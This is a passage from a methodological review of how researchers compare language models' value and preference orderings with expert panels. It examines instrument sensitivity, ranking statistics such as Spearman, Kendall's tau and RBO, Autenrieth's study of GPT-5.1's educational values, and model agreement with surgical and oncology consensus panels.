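In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) kept the models and the options fixed and changed only the instrument, meaning the format of the question. The options were 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown, human oversight and losing its memory between conversations. Hung used five instruments. The first was a forced choice, the second asked the model to predict its own forced choice, and the third asked for an exchange rate between outcomes. The other two were "ramps", which offered the model points with an increasing downside and recorded when it stopped taking them. One ramp described the downside in numbers and the other in words.

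Instruments with nearly the same questions gave similar results. Forced choices and predicted choices correlated at 0.99, and the numerical and verbal ramps at 0.86. But forced choices correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. A researcher could therefore compare the same model with the same panel using two reasonable instruments and reach opposite conclusions.

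Hung's main result is that 87.6% of the difference between models' orderings depends on the instrument. The models' orderings also had a good deal in common, which this figure leaves out but a comparison with a panel includes. When the shared part is added from Hung's breakdown and random variation between repeats is left out, about 70% of the variation between outcomes depends on the instrument, which is still a serious problem.

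Asking the same question more often hardly improves reliability. On a scale from 0 to 1, Hung estimates a reliability of 0.05 for one instrument used once and 0.35 for the full design of five instruments used five times each. Doubling the repeats would raise the full design's reliability to 0.38, while doubling the number of instruments would raise it to 0.52.

Three of the eight models in the study, including Claude, gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. Hung couldn't rule out a wording error that reversed the scores on the verbal ramp, although such an error wouldn't explain the near-zero correlation with the numerical ramp. All the outcomes concern how people treat the model, and its choices about teaching might be steadier. None of the instruments was a 1-to-9 rating scale, so the study doesn't show how far a model's ratings would differ from its choices.

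A model's answers also depend on the context and language in which it is questioned. Hung reports that when Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the context in which the models were supposedly working, the rates at which the models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, translating 18 dilemmas into English reversed between two and six of each model's choices. Autenrieth avoided the translation problem by questioning both the panel and the model in German.

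### From choices to behaviour

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven models would work for the outcomes to which their choices gave high utility scores. The researchers first fitted utility scores to each model's choices among outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The scores predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting, so the preferences were coherent by the usual standards.

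The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. The researchers told them that if a text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each model wrote one text for an outcome it had ranked high and another for an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of language models compared the two texts without seeing the promise, and preferred the one with the higher-ranked reward 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers instead urged the models to do their best, the judges preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time. The promised outcomes therefore had no measurable effect, even though the models could write better and the judges could tell when they did.

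This is good evidence against treating utility scores as motives, at least in models like those Zhou and Ackerman tested, which didn't include the most advanced ones. It is weaker evidence about an AI tutor, because comforting a pupil is something the tutor does, not a reward for doing something else. Zhou and Ackerman also mention earlier research in which models' preferences did predict their advice on donations and which requests they refused. Autenrieth acknowledges that choices between short descriptions may not predict what happens in a long lesson. Researchers would have to observe the model teaching to find out.

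### Comparing two orderings

Once the researcher has both orderings, she needs a number for how similar they are. The pooled order of the five experts in the previous section was honesty, autonomy, care, fairness. A model's order might be honesty, care, autonomy, fairness, with only the two middle values swapped.

If there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values. Honesty and fairness have the same rank in both orders, and autonomy and care each differ by one rank, so Σd² is 2. With n = 4, the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

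Kendall's tau, which is a different measure from Kendall's W, is the number of pairs of values that two lists rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four values make six pairs, and the two lists here agree on five and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's coefficient for the same lists is 0.8, so agreement will tend to look weaker in a study that reports tau.

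Both statistics treat a swap at the top like a swap at the bottom. A school that cares mostly about a tutor's first priority may prefer to count how many of the panel's top few values are also in the model's top few. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) extends this idea by finding the share of values in common in the top one, the top two, the top three and so on. It then takes a weighted average of these shares, where each weight is p times the one before. With p = 0.5, the top-one comparison gets half the weight. The table shows the model's order and two others, each of which swaps one pair of neighbours in the panel's order.

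| Model's order | Spearman | Kendall's tau | Top two in common | RBO (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, care, autonomy, fairness | 0.8 | 0.67 | 1 of 2 | 0.88 |
| Autonomy, honesty, care, fairness | 0.8 | 0.67 | 2 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Honesty, autonomy, fairness, care | 0.8 | 0.67 | 2 of 2 | 0.96 |

RBO separates the three orders clearly, but the scores depend on p. With p = 0.9, which spreads the weight further down the list, the model's order in the first row would score 0.96 instead of 0.88. Researchers should choose p before they see the results, just as a panel should fix its consensus criterion in advance.

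Four values can be ordered in 24 ways, and four of those orders have a correlation of at least 0.8 with the panel's. A model that ordered the values at random would therefore reach a correlation of at least 0.8 one time in six. This is much less likely to happen by chance with a longer list.

### The human ceiling

Individual experts don't match the pooled order perfectly, so it would be unfair to expect a model to. Researchers usually estimate the human ceiling by removing each expert in turn, comparing that expert's ranking with the pooled ranking of the rest, and averaging the results. For the five experts' final rankings, the average Spearman correlation is 0.62, so the model, at 0.8, seems to match the pooled order better than the experts do on average.

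But the third expert, whose ranking is identical to the model's, scores only 0.4. The model scores higher because it is compared with all five experts, including the one who agrees with it completely, while the third expert is compared only with the other four, who put fairness above care. If the model is also compared with each group of four in turn, its average falls to 0.65, barely above the experts' 0.62.

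*Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) used a human ceiling of this kind. Six experts in ethnographic analysis independently identified the values that people in China expressed in 12 interviews, each about two hours long. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes security and tradition, and received no Delphi feedback. A majority vote then determined the top three values for each interview. Four language models did the same task. Because the models were identifying other people's values, the results don't show which values the models themselves favour, but they do show how much the comparison with the experts depends on the choice of statistic.

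The best model, Qwen3, came very close to the experts on two measures that ignore order. On F1, which for two lists of three is the share of values in common, Qwen3 scored 56.6% and the experts 58.2%. On the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared values divided by the number of distinct values across both lists, Qwen3 scored 44.0% and the experts 44.5%. On RBO, which takes order into account, Qwen3 scored 37.1% and the experts 52.0%. Qwen3 found roughly the right values but was worse than the experts at ordering them. The other three models were further behind.

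The ceiling was low. An F1 of 58% means that an expert typically shared fewer than two of three values with the rest of the group, so a model could approach the ceiling and still often disagree with the experts. The experts' RBO scores also had a standard deviation of 32 points, and 12 interviews are too few to establish the exact size of a 15-point gap. As in the five-expert example, the models were compared with the vote of all six experts, while each expert was compared with the vote of only the other five, which may have slightly favoured the models.

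### Principles and scenarios

All these statistics assume that the panel and the model have ordered the same things, but in Autenrieth's study the experts rated general principles and the model chose between short scenes. An expert might give "pupils should discover things for themselves" a 9 but dislike the scene written to represent it. The model might choose that scene because it is friendly or vividly written.

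Models' priorities change between general statements and concrete cases. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) gave ten models a standard values questionnaire, with items such as a belief in equal opportunities for everyone, and then put them in situations where values conflicted. There, they gave less priority to broad social concerns and more to established practice, personal agency and the welfare of people close by. To find where such changes happen, *Alignment Revisited* (2025) asks a model to choose between two principles, then gives it concrete versions of the same choice and alters the advantages and disadvantages step by step until its answer changes.

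Experts, too, might well order values differently when judging scenarios than when ranking principles. A teacher who rates independence above comfort may still comfort a crying child. So if a panel ranks principles and a model judges scenarios, a difference between their orderings could come from their values or from the task, and the comparison can't show which.

Turning scenario scores back into an ordering of principles causes another problem. Autenrieth averaged the win rates of all the scenarios in each of the panel's eight themes, including those that went against a principle. Suppose the favourable, neutral and unfavourable scenarios for curiosity win 90%, 50% and 10% of their comparisons, while those for comfort win 80%, 60% and 40%. Comfort ranks higher, with an average of 60% against 50%, even though the model distinguishes much more sharply between encouraging curiosity and stifling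 it. The gap between the favourable and unfavourable scenarios would be a better measure of how much a principle matters to the model's choices, and it is 80 points for curiosity and 40 for comfort.

The panel's ratings also show a ceiling effect. The median was 9 in seven of the eight themes, and a rank correlation with so many ties would mean little.

The code study in the previous section avoided the mismatch by giving engineers and students the same eight snippets. A value study could similarly ask the experts to make some of the model's forced choices. The full set of 10,296 pairs is too many for a panellist, but using one favourable scenario from each of eight themes would leave only 28 pairs.

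## What did the study of educational values find?

Autenrieth, a doctoral candidate at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, posted his study as a preprint in February 2026. His two main conclusions are that GPT-5.1 largely agrees with the experts where they agree with one another, and that it diverges from them "precisely" where they disagree. His data give some support to the first conclusion, although the test was easy to pass. The second follows largely from how he defined disagreement.

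### How the panel answered

Autenrieth began with a half-day workshop for ten experts from educational science, computer science, cultural education, media education and research on inclusion. He asked them which values an AI system must embody before anyone uses it for teaching, and sorted their answers into 48 principles under eight themes. Workshop participants answer in front of one another, so this round lacked a Delphi panel's usual anonymity. He also asked only for essential values, which helps explain why the panel later gave most of them top marks.

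For the second round he enlarged the panel to 23, choosing people for their publications or practical experience and letting existing members nominate others. The experts rated every principle from 1 to 9. His consensus criterion required an interquartile range of at most 1 and a rating of 8 or 9 from at least 70% of the panel, which meant at least 17 experts. Of the 48 principles, 29 met it. The table shows how they were spread across the themes and gives the model's average win rate for each theme.

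| Theme | Principles | Consensus in round 2 | Median rating | GPT-5.1's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional and aesthetic experience | 4 | 0 | 7 | 60% |
| Basic teaching attitudes | 6 | 3 | 9 | 58% |
| Learning and knowledge construction | 7 | 7 | 9 | 56% |
| Social and democratic values | 11 | 6 | 9 | 52% |
| Worldview and values | 4 | 3 | 9 | 50% |
| Learning goals and skills | 7 | 5 | 9 | 48% |
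| Skills for the future | 6 | 5 | 9 | 43% |
| Preparing for advanced AI | 3 | 0 | 9 | 41% |

All seven principles on learning passed. They include letting pupils build their own understanding, encouraging critical thinking, tolerating mistakes and allowing time for deep learning. Autenrieth writes that the experts "unanimously agree" on them, but a principle could pass even if six of the 23 rated it 7 or lower.

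None of the four emotional principles reached the threshold of 17 experts rating it 8 or 9. Acknowledging what pupils perceive through their senses came closest, with 15. Attending to a pupil's emotional well-being had 11, while "flow" (complete absorption in a task) and sudden insights that spark curiosity had 10 each.

Autenrieth describes two camps on these questions. About 45% of the experts think AI can improve the atmosphere for learning, and about 55% have fundamental concerns about authenticity, manipulation or a machine's ability to deal with feelings. The ratings suggest a milder split. The share who gave the first three principles an 8 or 9 is close to 45%, but each of those principles had a median of 7, so more than half the panel rated it well above the midpoint of the scale. The larger camp therefore seems to include people who gave a 7. Some experts did have real doubts, since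 the published figures for flow, with an IQR of 4, imply that at least six rated it 5 or lower.

The three principles on preparing pupils for advanced AI also failed, although the theme's median rating was 9, the highest possible. Autenrieth takes this to mean that the experts agreed such preparation was important but disagreed about how to do it and how much of it pupils need. His contested items therefore include some principles that divided the panel and others that most experts rated very highly but a minority rated lower.

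Seventeen of the 23 experts answered the third round, after seeing a summary of the group's ratings. Autenrieth gave them new wordings and concrete examples for six of the 19 contested principles, and two of the six now passed. The IQR fell from 1.5 to 0 for treating diversity as a resource, and from 1.5 to 1 for a principle called "connected living". The experts did not rate the other 13 again, so those stayed contested by default. The wording, feedback and panel membership all changed at once, which makes it hard to say why the two principles passed. The experts who stayed mostly kept their views, changing only about one rating in eight between the rounds.

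The third round also gave the panel nine pairs of contrasting versions of contested principles. One pair contrasted comforting an unhappy pupil, which 5.9% of the experts chose, with referring him to a person, which 47.1% chose. The other 47.1% chose both. Autenrieth calls the experts "genuinely split" and sees no consensus position, but 16 of the 17 chose referral, either alone or with comfort. If GPT-5.1 always comforted pupils itself and never referred them to anyone, its behaviour would conflict with the answers of nearly the whole panel.

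The panel did one ranking, in the second round, when the experts put four approaches to pupils' performance in order. The process-oriented approach came first for 40.9% of them, the collaborative one for 31.8% and the one centred on individual development for 27.3%. Nobody put the achievement-oriented approach first, and 81.8% put it last. (These percentages fit 22 voters, so one expert probably skipped the question.) The panel clearly liked the achievement-oriented approach least, but the other three all had a median rank of 2, so the ranking gives little evidence of which one it liked best.

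### What GPT-5.1 preferred

Autenrieth questioned the model in early December 2025. Putting all 10,296 pairs of his 144 scenarios to it ten times took 102,960 calls.

GPT-5.1 gave the same answer all ten times for 74% of the pairs and split evenly on 10%. He concludes from its 99.78% transitivity and 92.79% fit that a single scale describes the model's preferences well. He didn't test whether several orderings would fit better, though Chawla and colleagues later tested this with other models.

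The utility scores ran from −9.65 to +6.62. These are the five highest and the five lowest.

| Rank | Scenario | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adapting automatically to a visual impairment | +6.62 |
| 2 | Exploring a pupil's unusual ideas | +5.17 |
| 3 | Using examples from different parts of the world | +5.15 |
| 4 | Separating facts from opinions and marking scientific consensus | +5.15 |
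| 5 | Asking "What do you notice?" so that pupils find a pattern | +5.07 |
| 140 | Classifying pupils by performance | −6.33 |
| 141 | Promising that technology will solve everything | −6.53 |
| 142 | Sorting pupils by cultural background | −6.85 |
| 143 | Presenting society's problems as unsolvable | −6.89 |
| 144 | Presenting Western culture as superior | −9.65 |

The accessibility scenario is clearly ahead of the rest, but the next four are almost tied. If each had a standard deviation of 1, the model would choose the second over the fifth in about 53% of runs. A school can therefore learn almost nothing from their order about whether the model gives more weight to creativity or to discovery.

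The scenarios at the bottom of the list are easier to interpret but less informative, because few teachers would defend any of them. Autenrieth says that writing three versions of each principle prevents social desirability bias, the tendency to give whichever answer sounds best, but it's hard to see how. A model can reject the claim that Western culture is superior without having a philosophy of education, and Autenrieth himself suggests that the claim's very low score may come from training designed to reduce cultural bias.

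### Agreement where the experts agree

Autenrieth compares the model with the panel's consensus by listing seven principles and describing the model's behaviour on each. He labels the agreement "high" for six of them and "very high" for inclusion and diversity. These labels are his own judgements. He reports no rank correlation and doesn't say what result would have counted as "medium" or "low".

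Most of the study's evidence comes from the two ends of the utility scale. This makes agreement with the expert panel easy to find, because 29 of the 48 principles had reached consensus. If the model's five favourite scenarios were picked at random from the 48 favourable ones, about three would illustrate a consensus principle. A more convincing test would report how strongly the model preferred the favourable version of each of the 29 consensus principles to the unfavourable one. It would do the same for the 19 contested principles, since a model that simply prefers whatever sounds kind and modern would score well on both sets.

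Some of the matches are also loose. The study matches the panel's tolerance of mistakes to GPT-5.1's rejection of teaching that focuses on pupils' deficits, and the panel's preference for process over achievement to the model's rejection of sorting people into categories. But a teacher could refuse to sort pupils by performance and still care mainly about their exam results. The model never ranked the four approaches that the experts ranked, although this would have taken only six pairwise comparisons.

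The match on transparency is the weakest. The experts reached consensus that an AI system should make its own reasoning transparent. Autenrieth matches this principle with the fourth-ranked scenario, where the tutor separates facts from opinions, which is a different skill. A tutor could label every opinion correctly without ever explaining how it reached an answer. He later uses the same scenario, with the same score of +5.15, as evidence that the model diverges from the experts, but it can't be good evidence for both agreement and divergence.

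The match on learning by discovery is better. The experts agreed that pupils should build their own understanding, and the scenario in which the tutor asks pupils what they notice came fifth out of 144. The unfavourable version here is realistic, because many good teachers explain a rule before setting exercises on it and would defend doing so. If GPT-5.1 prefers discovery to explanation, its preference matches the panel's view, which other teachers might reject.

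So Autenrieth's first conclusion is plausible. GPT-5.1 favours many of the things these experts favour, at least in short descriptions. But this is agreement about which principles are good. A value ordering also ranks them by importance, and the panel's ratings provide little information about that. All seven principles on learning had a median of 9 and an IQR of 1, so the published figures don't show whether the experts ranked critical thinking above or below creativity. A model could rank the seven in any of 5,040 orders and match those figures equally well.

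Comparing whole themes doesn't help, because of the ceiling effect in the panel's ratings. Seven of the eight themes have the same median, so the apparently considerable disagreement between the panel's medians and the model's win rates (a Spearman correlation of −0.58) comes entirely from the emotional theme.

Autenrieth might have got more from the same ratings if he had ranked the principles by the share of experts who rated them 8 or 9, as the Quebec researchers did with heart care. This would separate a principle that 95% of the panel rated that highly from one that 75% did. The differences would be small, and with 23 experts some would be due to chance, but he could at least have calculated a correlation from them.

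### A contested principle has no answer to match

Autenrieth's second conclusion is that GPT-5.1 diverges from the experts on questions that divide them, where it takes firm positions. He calls this conclusion the most significant for alignment research.

Contested principles have no agreed answer for the model to match. If any firm position counts as a departure from the experts' ambivalence, the model will diverge on these principles whichever side it takes. A model that chose at random whether to firmly support or oppose each of the 48 principles would diverge from the panel on about half of the 29 consensus principles, because it would oppose them, and on all 19 contested ones. It too would diverge most where the experts disagree, even though its positions had nothing to do with theirs.

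GPT-5.1 did better than the coin-flipper on consensus principles, so the pattern is partly informative. But the first conclusion already covers that agreement, and the rest of the pattern follows from the definition.

The comparison also treats a divided group as though it were an undecided person. At least six experts rated flow at 5 or below, and ten rated it 8 or 9. A model that strongly favours flow agrees with those ten, and it diverges from the panel only in the sense that each of them does. To find out whether the model is unusual, Autenrieth would need to compare how far its answers are from each expert's with how far the experts' answers are from one another. This comparison would need to cover both consensus and contested principles and use the same questions for everyone.

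A model asked the same question ten times can express something like a group's division by choosing each option about half the time, as GPT-5.1 did for 1,018 pairs. But most of the 10,296 pairs compared scenarios about two different principles. A model that chooses a scenario about flow over one about technology hasn't taken a side in the experts' dispute about whether an AI tutor should try to produce flow.

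For the emotional theme, Autenrieth compares the experts' split over comfort and referral with GPT-5.1's strong preference for insight, flow and emotional responsiveness. These are different questions, since a tutor can help a pupil become absorbed in a puzzle and still send him to his teacher when he is upset. The experts' median on insight and flow was 7 out of 9, so most of them leaned the same way as the model. Autenrieth reports no choice by the model between comfort and referral, where the panel's answers are most interesting. He built the 144 scenarios from the 48 principles, while the nine pairs came from the panel's third round. Giving GPT-5.1 those nine pairs, with "both, depending on the situation" as a third option, would have produced a direct comparison with little extra work.

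Autenrieth's other example concerns facts and values. Of the 17 experts, five (29.4%) wanted an AI system to pass on values actively, three (17.6%) wanted it to stay neutral, and nine (52.9%) thought both approaches important. GPT-5.1 gave −6.28 to false balance, which usually means treating well-supported and poorly supported claims as equals, and +5.15 to separating facts from opinions. Autenrieth counts this as taking a side. But a teacher can stay neutral about how people should vote and still tell pupils that vaccines don't cause autism. Any of the three groups of experts could accept the model's scores, so the scores don't show that it diverged from any of them.

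### Did the model put emotion first?

The experts gave the emotional theme the lowest median of the eight, but it had the model's highest win rate, 60%. This is the one result that the definition of disagreement can't explain. If the model really gives the most weight to what the panel thought least important, they disagree in the ordinary sense, and a school would want to know that.

The win rate is poor evidence for this, however, because it includes the unfavourable scenarios, and a theme can do well just because those are mild. Autenrieth's results suggest that this may have happened. None of the model's five favourite or five least favourite scenarios comes from the emotional theme, so the theme could have reached 60% simply because its unfavourable scenarios didn't lose heavily. The opposite of encouraging flow, for example, may be no worse than a dull lesson, whereas the opposite of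 treating cultures as equals is an offensive claim.

The theme on skills for the future shows the same effect in reverse. It contains two of the five lowest-scoring scenarios, one promising that technology will solve everything and one presenting society's problems as unsolvable. These would lose nearly all their comparisons, which pulls down the theme's average. The model's firm rejection of bad teaching about the future therefore contributes to the theme's low win rate of 43%, which a reader could mistake for indifference to the subject.

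That theme also makes the word "precisely" hard to justify. Five of its six principles reached consensus and its median was 9, yet it has the model's second-lowest win rate. If a high win rate for a theme the experts doubted counts as divergence, a low one for a theme they endorsed should count too. Across the eight themes, the Spearman correlation between the win rate and the share of principles that reached consensus is about −0.16, which is close to no relationship. The two themes in which no principle reached consensus had the highest and lowest win rates. Autenrieth calls this striking, but the more natural conclusion is that a theme's win rate has little to do with whether the experts agreed about it.

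The emotional theme's lead is also fragile, because its four principles have only 12 scenarios in total. If one unfavourable scenario were mild enough to win 65% of its comparisons, replacing it with a harsher version that won only 5% would lower the theme's average from 60% to 55% and move it from first place to third. Autenrieth doesn't describe the panellists checking whether the scenarios were equally extreme, or even whether they represented the principles.

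When every scenario is compared with every other, each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average win rate must be 50%. With three scenarios for each principle, the theme averages he reports come to 51.4% overall, a difference too large to be due to rounding. He may have grouped some scenarios or counted ties differently. The discrepancy is minor, but it is nearly as large as the two-point gap between the first and second themes.

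The win rate among favourable scenarios alone would be a fairer measure, because it comes closest to the tutor's dilemma, where both options are good and there isn't time for both. Autenrieth's published averages don't show whether the emotional theme would still come first on that measure. But he has put all 102,960 answers, the German scenarios and his analysis code online, so anyone can calculate it, or the gap between favourable and unfavourable scenarios, without querying the model again.

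### What Autenrieth concludes

Autenrieth is more careful about what divergence means than about where it occurs. He argues that it need not be misalignment, because GPT-5.1 may have taken "one coherent stance within the space of reasonable human disagreement". He contrasts this with a model that pursues harmful goals, and he wants users to know which positions a model holds. That is sensible even if the divergences aren't where he says they are, but it doesn't settle what a model should do when experts are divided.

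He doesn't claim to know where the model's preferences come from. One possibility is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce more of the kind those people prefer. If they liked sympathetic answers, the model would learn to give them. The preferences could also come from the texts it learned from, or appear as models get larger. His data can't distinguish between these explanations, so they give little support to his suggestion that agreement with educators may be partly "emergent without explicit programming". Training a model to be polite and fair could affect how it chooses between two lessons even if nobody programmed a view about fractions into it.

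He also worries that pupils would benefit unequally. He argues that open questions and unhurried discovery are more common in well-resourced schools, so their pupils may get more out of a tutor that teaches this way. That could be right, but it is equally possible that such a tutor would most help pupils whose teachers never ask them what they notice. The study included no pupils, so it offers no evidence either way.

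Besides the doubt about whether short choices predict long lessons, Autenrieth acknowledges that the study covers only one model at one point in time, and that its questions were in German and drew on German debates about education. The same model might answer differently in English, and a British or Japanese panel might want different things from it.

The study tested only GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since superseded and withdrew from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about a month after the preprint appeared. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, developers can still use it through the company's programming interface, so other researchers can repeat the experiment for now. But a pupil who opens ChatGPT today gets a different model, and the study doesn't show whether that model has the same preferences. Chawla and colleagues used only models whose weights anyone can download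 and keep, because a company can change or remove a model that it hosts.

Autenrieth planned to compare Claude, Gemini and open-source models in early 2026. By early October he did not appear to have published the results.

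## Do models depart from experts mainly where experts disagree?

Autenrieth claims that models depart from experts mainly where experts disagree. A fairer test of this claim needs a panel that published how many experts supported each item, so that readers can check whether models match the panel less closely where its experts agreed less. Several medical panels have published these figures, and researchers have put the same questions to language models.

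These panels dealt with professional priorities and clinical judgements, not moral values. Surgeons who disagree about whether a paper should describe the forceps aren't disagreeing about right and wrong, and cancer specialists often disagree because no trial has settled the question. Comparing a model with these panels therefore can't show what the model values, but it can show how the model's agreement with a panel changes as the panelists disagree more, and whether something other than values could produce Autenrieth's pattern.

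### What spine surgeons want research to report

The most detailed test used a true Delphi panel. *Spine endoscopic surgery establishment for disc disease (Neurocore-SENSED)* (Al Barajraji, Barrit and colleagues, 2025) asked 77 surgeons what research on endoscopic surgery for disc disease should report, and 58 completed all three rounds. An item reached strong agreement if at least 75% endorsed it. Items endorsed by 50% to 75% went to another round, where they needed 66% for moderate agreement. Almost all (99%) wanted studies to report the patient's age, but only 30% wanted the forceps and graspers reported.

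*Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* (İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues, 2026) gave 166 of these items to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The surgeons had reached strong agreement on 82, moderate agreement on 16 and no consensus on 68. Each model rated each item once, in a new conversation without web search, choosing one of five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" on whether research should systematically report the item.

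| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation with the surgeons, all 166 items | 0.565 | 0.709 | 0.622 |
| Correlation within the 82 strong-agreement items | 0.350 | 0.463 | 0.398 |
| Correlation within the 68 no-consensus items | 0.292 | 0.373 | 0.288 |
| Items the model endorsed ("agree" or "strongly agree") | 95.8% | 87.3% | 81.3% |
| Items placed in the same category as the surgeons | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.6% |
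| Weighted kappa | 0.076 | 0.152 | 0.191 |

All three models ranked the items similarly to the surgeons. Gemini's ranking was the closest, by a margin too large to be chance, but the gap between Claude and GPT-5.2 could be chance.

The correlations are lower within each group than overall, which is normal because support varies less within a group, such as the items with 75% to 100% support, than across all items. The comparison between the two groups matters more for Autenrieth's claim. Each model's correlation was slightly lower on the contested items, by between 0.06 and 0.11, but with 82 items in one group and 68 in the other, gaps of that size could easily be chance. Even among items that divided the surgeons, the models tended to give higher ratings to those with more support.

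### Models endorsed nearly everything

A correlation measures whether the items are in the right order, and a model can get the order right while endorsing nearly all of them. GPT-5.2 endorsed 159 of the 166. All three models endorsed 31 items that fewer than half the surgeons supported, including the forceps, the speed settings of devices (38%) and details of regulatory approval (35%). İyigün and colleagues found only one item that at least 85% of the surgeons supported but at least one model did not. These two counts use different criteria, but a stricter comparison would also be lopsided. At most seven items could have gone unendorsed by all three models, because GPT-5.2 endorsed all but seven.

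İyigün and colleagues counted a model's "agree" or "strongly agree" as strong agreement, the middle answer as moderate agreement, and either form of "disagree" as no consensus. A program that answered "agree" to every item without reading it would match the surgeons on all 82 strong-agreement items and on none of the 68 contested ones, so it would depart from them mostly on items where they disagreed with each other. Its overall score would be 49.4%. The real models scored between 50.6% and 51.8%, which is two to four items better. In this comparison, a tendency to agree is enough to produce Autenrieth's pattern.

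The scoring also treats some reasonable answers as failures. Only 64% of the surgeons endorsed reporting wrong-site surgery (an operation on the wrong part of the body), just short of consensus. A model could match the panel only by disagreeing that research should report it. Claude and Gemini gave all 14 complications the highest rating, and many patients would agree with them about wrong-site surgery. İyigün and colleagues don't count divergence from the surgeons as error.

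Part of the gap may come from differences in the task. The surgeons seem to have picked items from multiple-choice lists, where they could see everything that might go into a report. A surgeon who left the forceps unticked may have thought that other details mattered more. The models judged each item in a separate conversation, so they didn't have to weigh it against the others.

The published data also lack percentages for 17 of the 183 items the surgeons considered. İyigün (2026), in *Discrepancies between the reported item counts and the appendices*, found that all 17 belong to the no-consensus group, and suspects a typesetting error. These items make up a fifth of that group, so if the models would have endorsed most of them too, the true imbalance is larger than 31 to 1.

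### Changing the format and the statistic

İyigün and colleagues repeated 40 of the items in what they call a forced-choice format, in which the model could reply only with a single digit. Unlike in the forced-choice comparisons described earlier, the model still rated one item at a time. The share of items endorsed fell from 95% to 65% for GPT-5.2, from 85% to 70% for Gemini, and only from 75% to 72.5% for Claude. The correlations with the surgeons' ordering persisted.

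GPT-5.2 was the most approving of the three models under the original format and the least approving under the new one. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain this, since each model's ratings stayed within one point across three runs for at least 85% of the items. But the new prompt also told the models not to decline to answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of the single-digit format.

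The ranking of the models also depended on the statistic. GPT-5.2 had the highest raw agreement with the surgeons and Claude the lowest, but weighted kappa reverses that order. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with partial credit for near misses. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. GPT-5.2 came closest to always answering "agree". A model that did so would have a kappa of 0 however often it matched the surgeons, because chance agreement depends on how often each side uses each category.

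İyigün and colleagues conclude that kappa can't be used to rank these models. Their caution is sensible, since all three score about 0.35 on Gwet's AC2, a statistic that lopsided answers affect less. But the lower kappa that lopsided answers produce partly reflects a real weakness, because if a model approves of nearly everything, its approval carries little information about what the surgeons approved of.

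They also tried counting only "strongly agree" as strong agreement, "agree" as moderate agreement and everything else as no consensus. Kappa rose to 0.31 for GPT-5.2, 0.45 for Claude and 0.50 for Gemini, which now came first. So the models separated items the experts agreed on from contested ones to a fair extent, largely by answering "strongly agree" to the agreed items and "agree" to the contested ones. The paper's conclusion that models "cannot reliably distinguish" them depends partly on treating those two answers as the same. The more generous rule would still need to be tested on new items.

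### Had the models already seen the answers?

The surgeons' consensus appeared in September 2025, before İyigün and colleagues questioned the models, so a model might have learned the results in training. To check, the researchers asked each model for details such as the authors, the panel size and the percentages for particular items. Two of the questions were about items the researchers had invented.

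No model correctly identified who wrote the consensus or how many surgeons took part. GPT-5.2 gave confident figures or classifications for seven questions and was right once, answering that 92% of the surgeons endorsed reporting the irrigation pump's settings. But it also gave 92% for an invented item, so it was probably correct by chance. Excluding the pump item changed GPT-5.2's correlation by less than 0.002.

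The invented items make this a better check than asking a model whether it recognises the paper. It still can't rule out exposure, since training on a document can shift a model's answers even if the model can't recite it. The 31 items are better evidence that the models hadn't memorised the results, because a model that had memorised that only 30% of surgeons cared about forceps would probably have rated forceps lower.

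Al Barajraji and colleagues drew up their first list from published research, and the models learned from much the same literature. Some of the agreement may come from this shared source, as İyigün and colleagues acknowledge. Web search and memory tests also can't remove this more general overlap.

### Breast cancer specialists at St. Gallen

Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda (2026) tested the pattern more directly in *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*. They used 81 multiple-choice questions from the 2025 St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Conference, which asks specialists about treatments for which the evidence is unclear. Between 61 and 69 experts answered each question in an electronic vote rather than a Delphi study. The panel at the previous conference voted before the meeting and then discussed the results there, according to *Radiotherapy statements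 of the 18th St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus Conference*.

GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini Flash 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 answered each question once. Together they chose the panel's most popular answer 58.6% of the time, compared with 29.8% expected from random guessing. They scored highest on yes-or-no questions, at 65%, but this was their smallest improvement over guessing and not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. On questions with five or more options they scored 42.6%, compared with 18.8% expected by chance.

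The measure of consensus strength accounts for the number of options. It is 0 when the most popular answer gets no more votes than an even split would give it, and 100 when everyone chooses it. If 60% of the panel chooses one of three options, the strength is (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 40 out of 100. The odds that a model matched the panel rose by a factor of 1.04 with each extra point, or about 1.5 with every ten points. The models matched the panel less than half the time when consensus was weak, and 75% to 100% of the time when the panel was nearly unanimous.

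The panel's own members would show the same pattern, so it is weaker support for Autenrieth than it appears. An expert picked at random has a 90% chance of having chosen an answer that 90% of the panel chose, and a 45% chance of having chosen one that 45% chose. A better test is whether a model's agreement falls faster than an expert's as consensus weakens. The table gives estimates of this for GPT-5, using the coefficients that Oseledchyk and colleagues published.

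| Consensus strength | Random expert, 3 options | GPT-5, 3 options | Random expert, 5 options | GPT-5, 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 29% | 20% | 11% |
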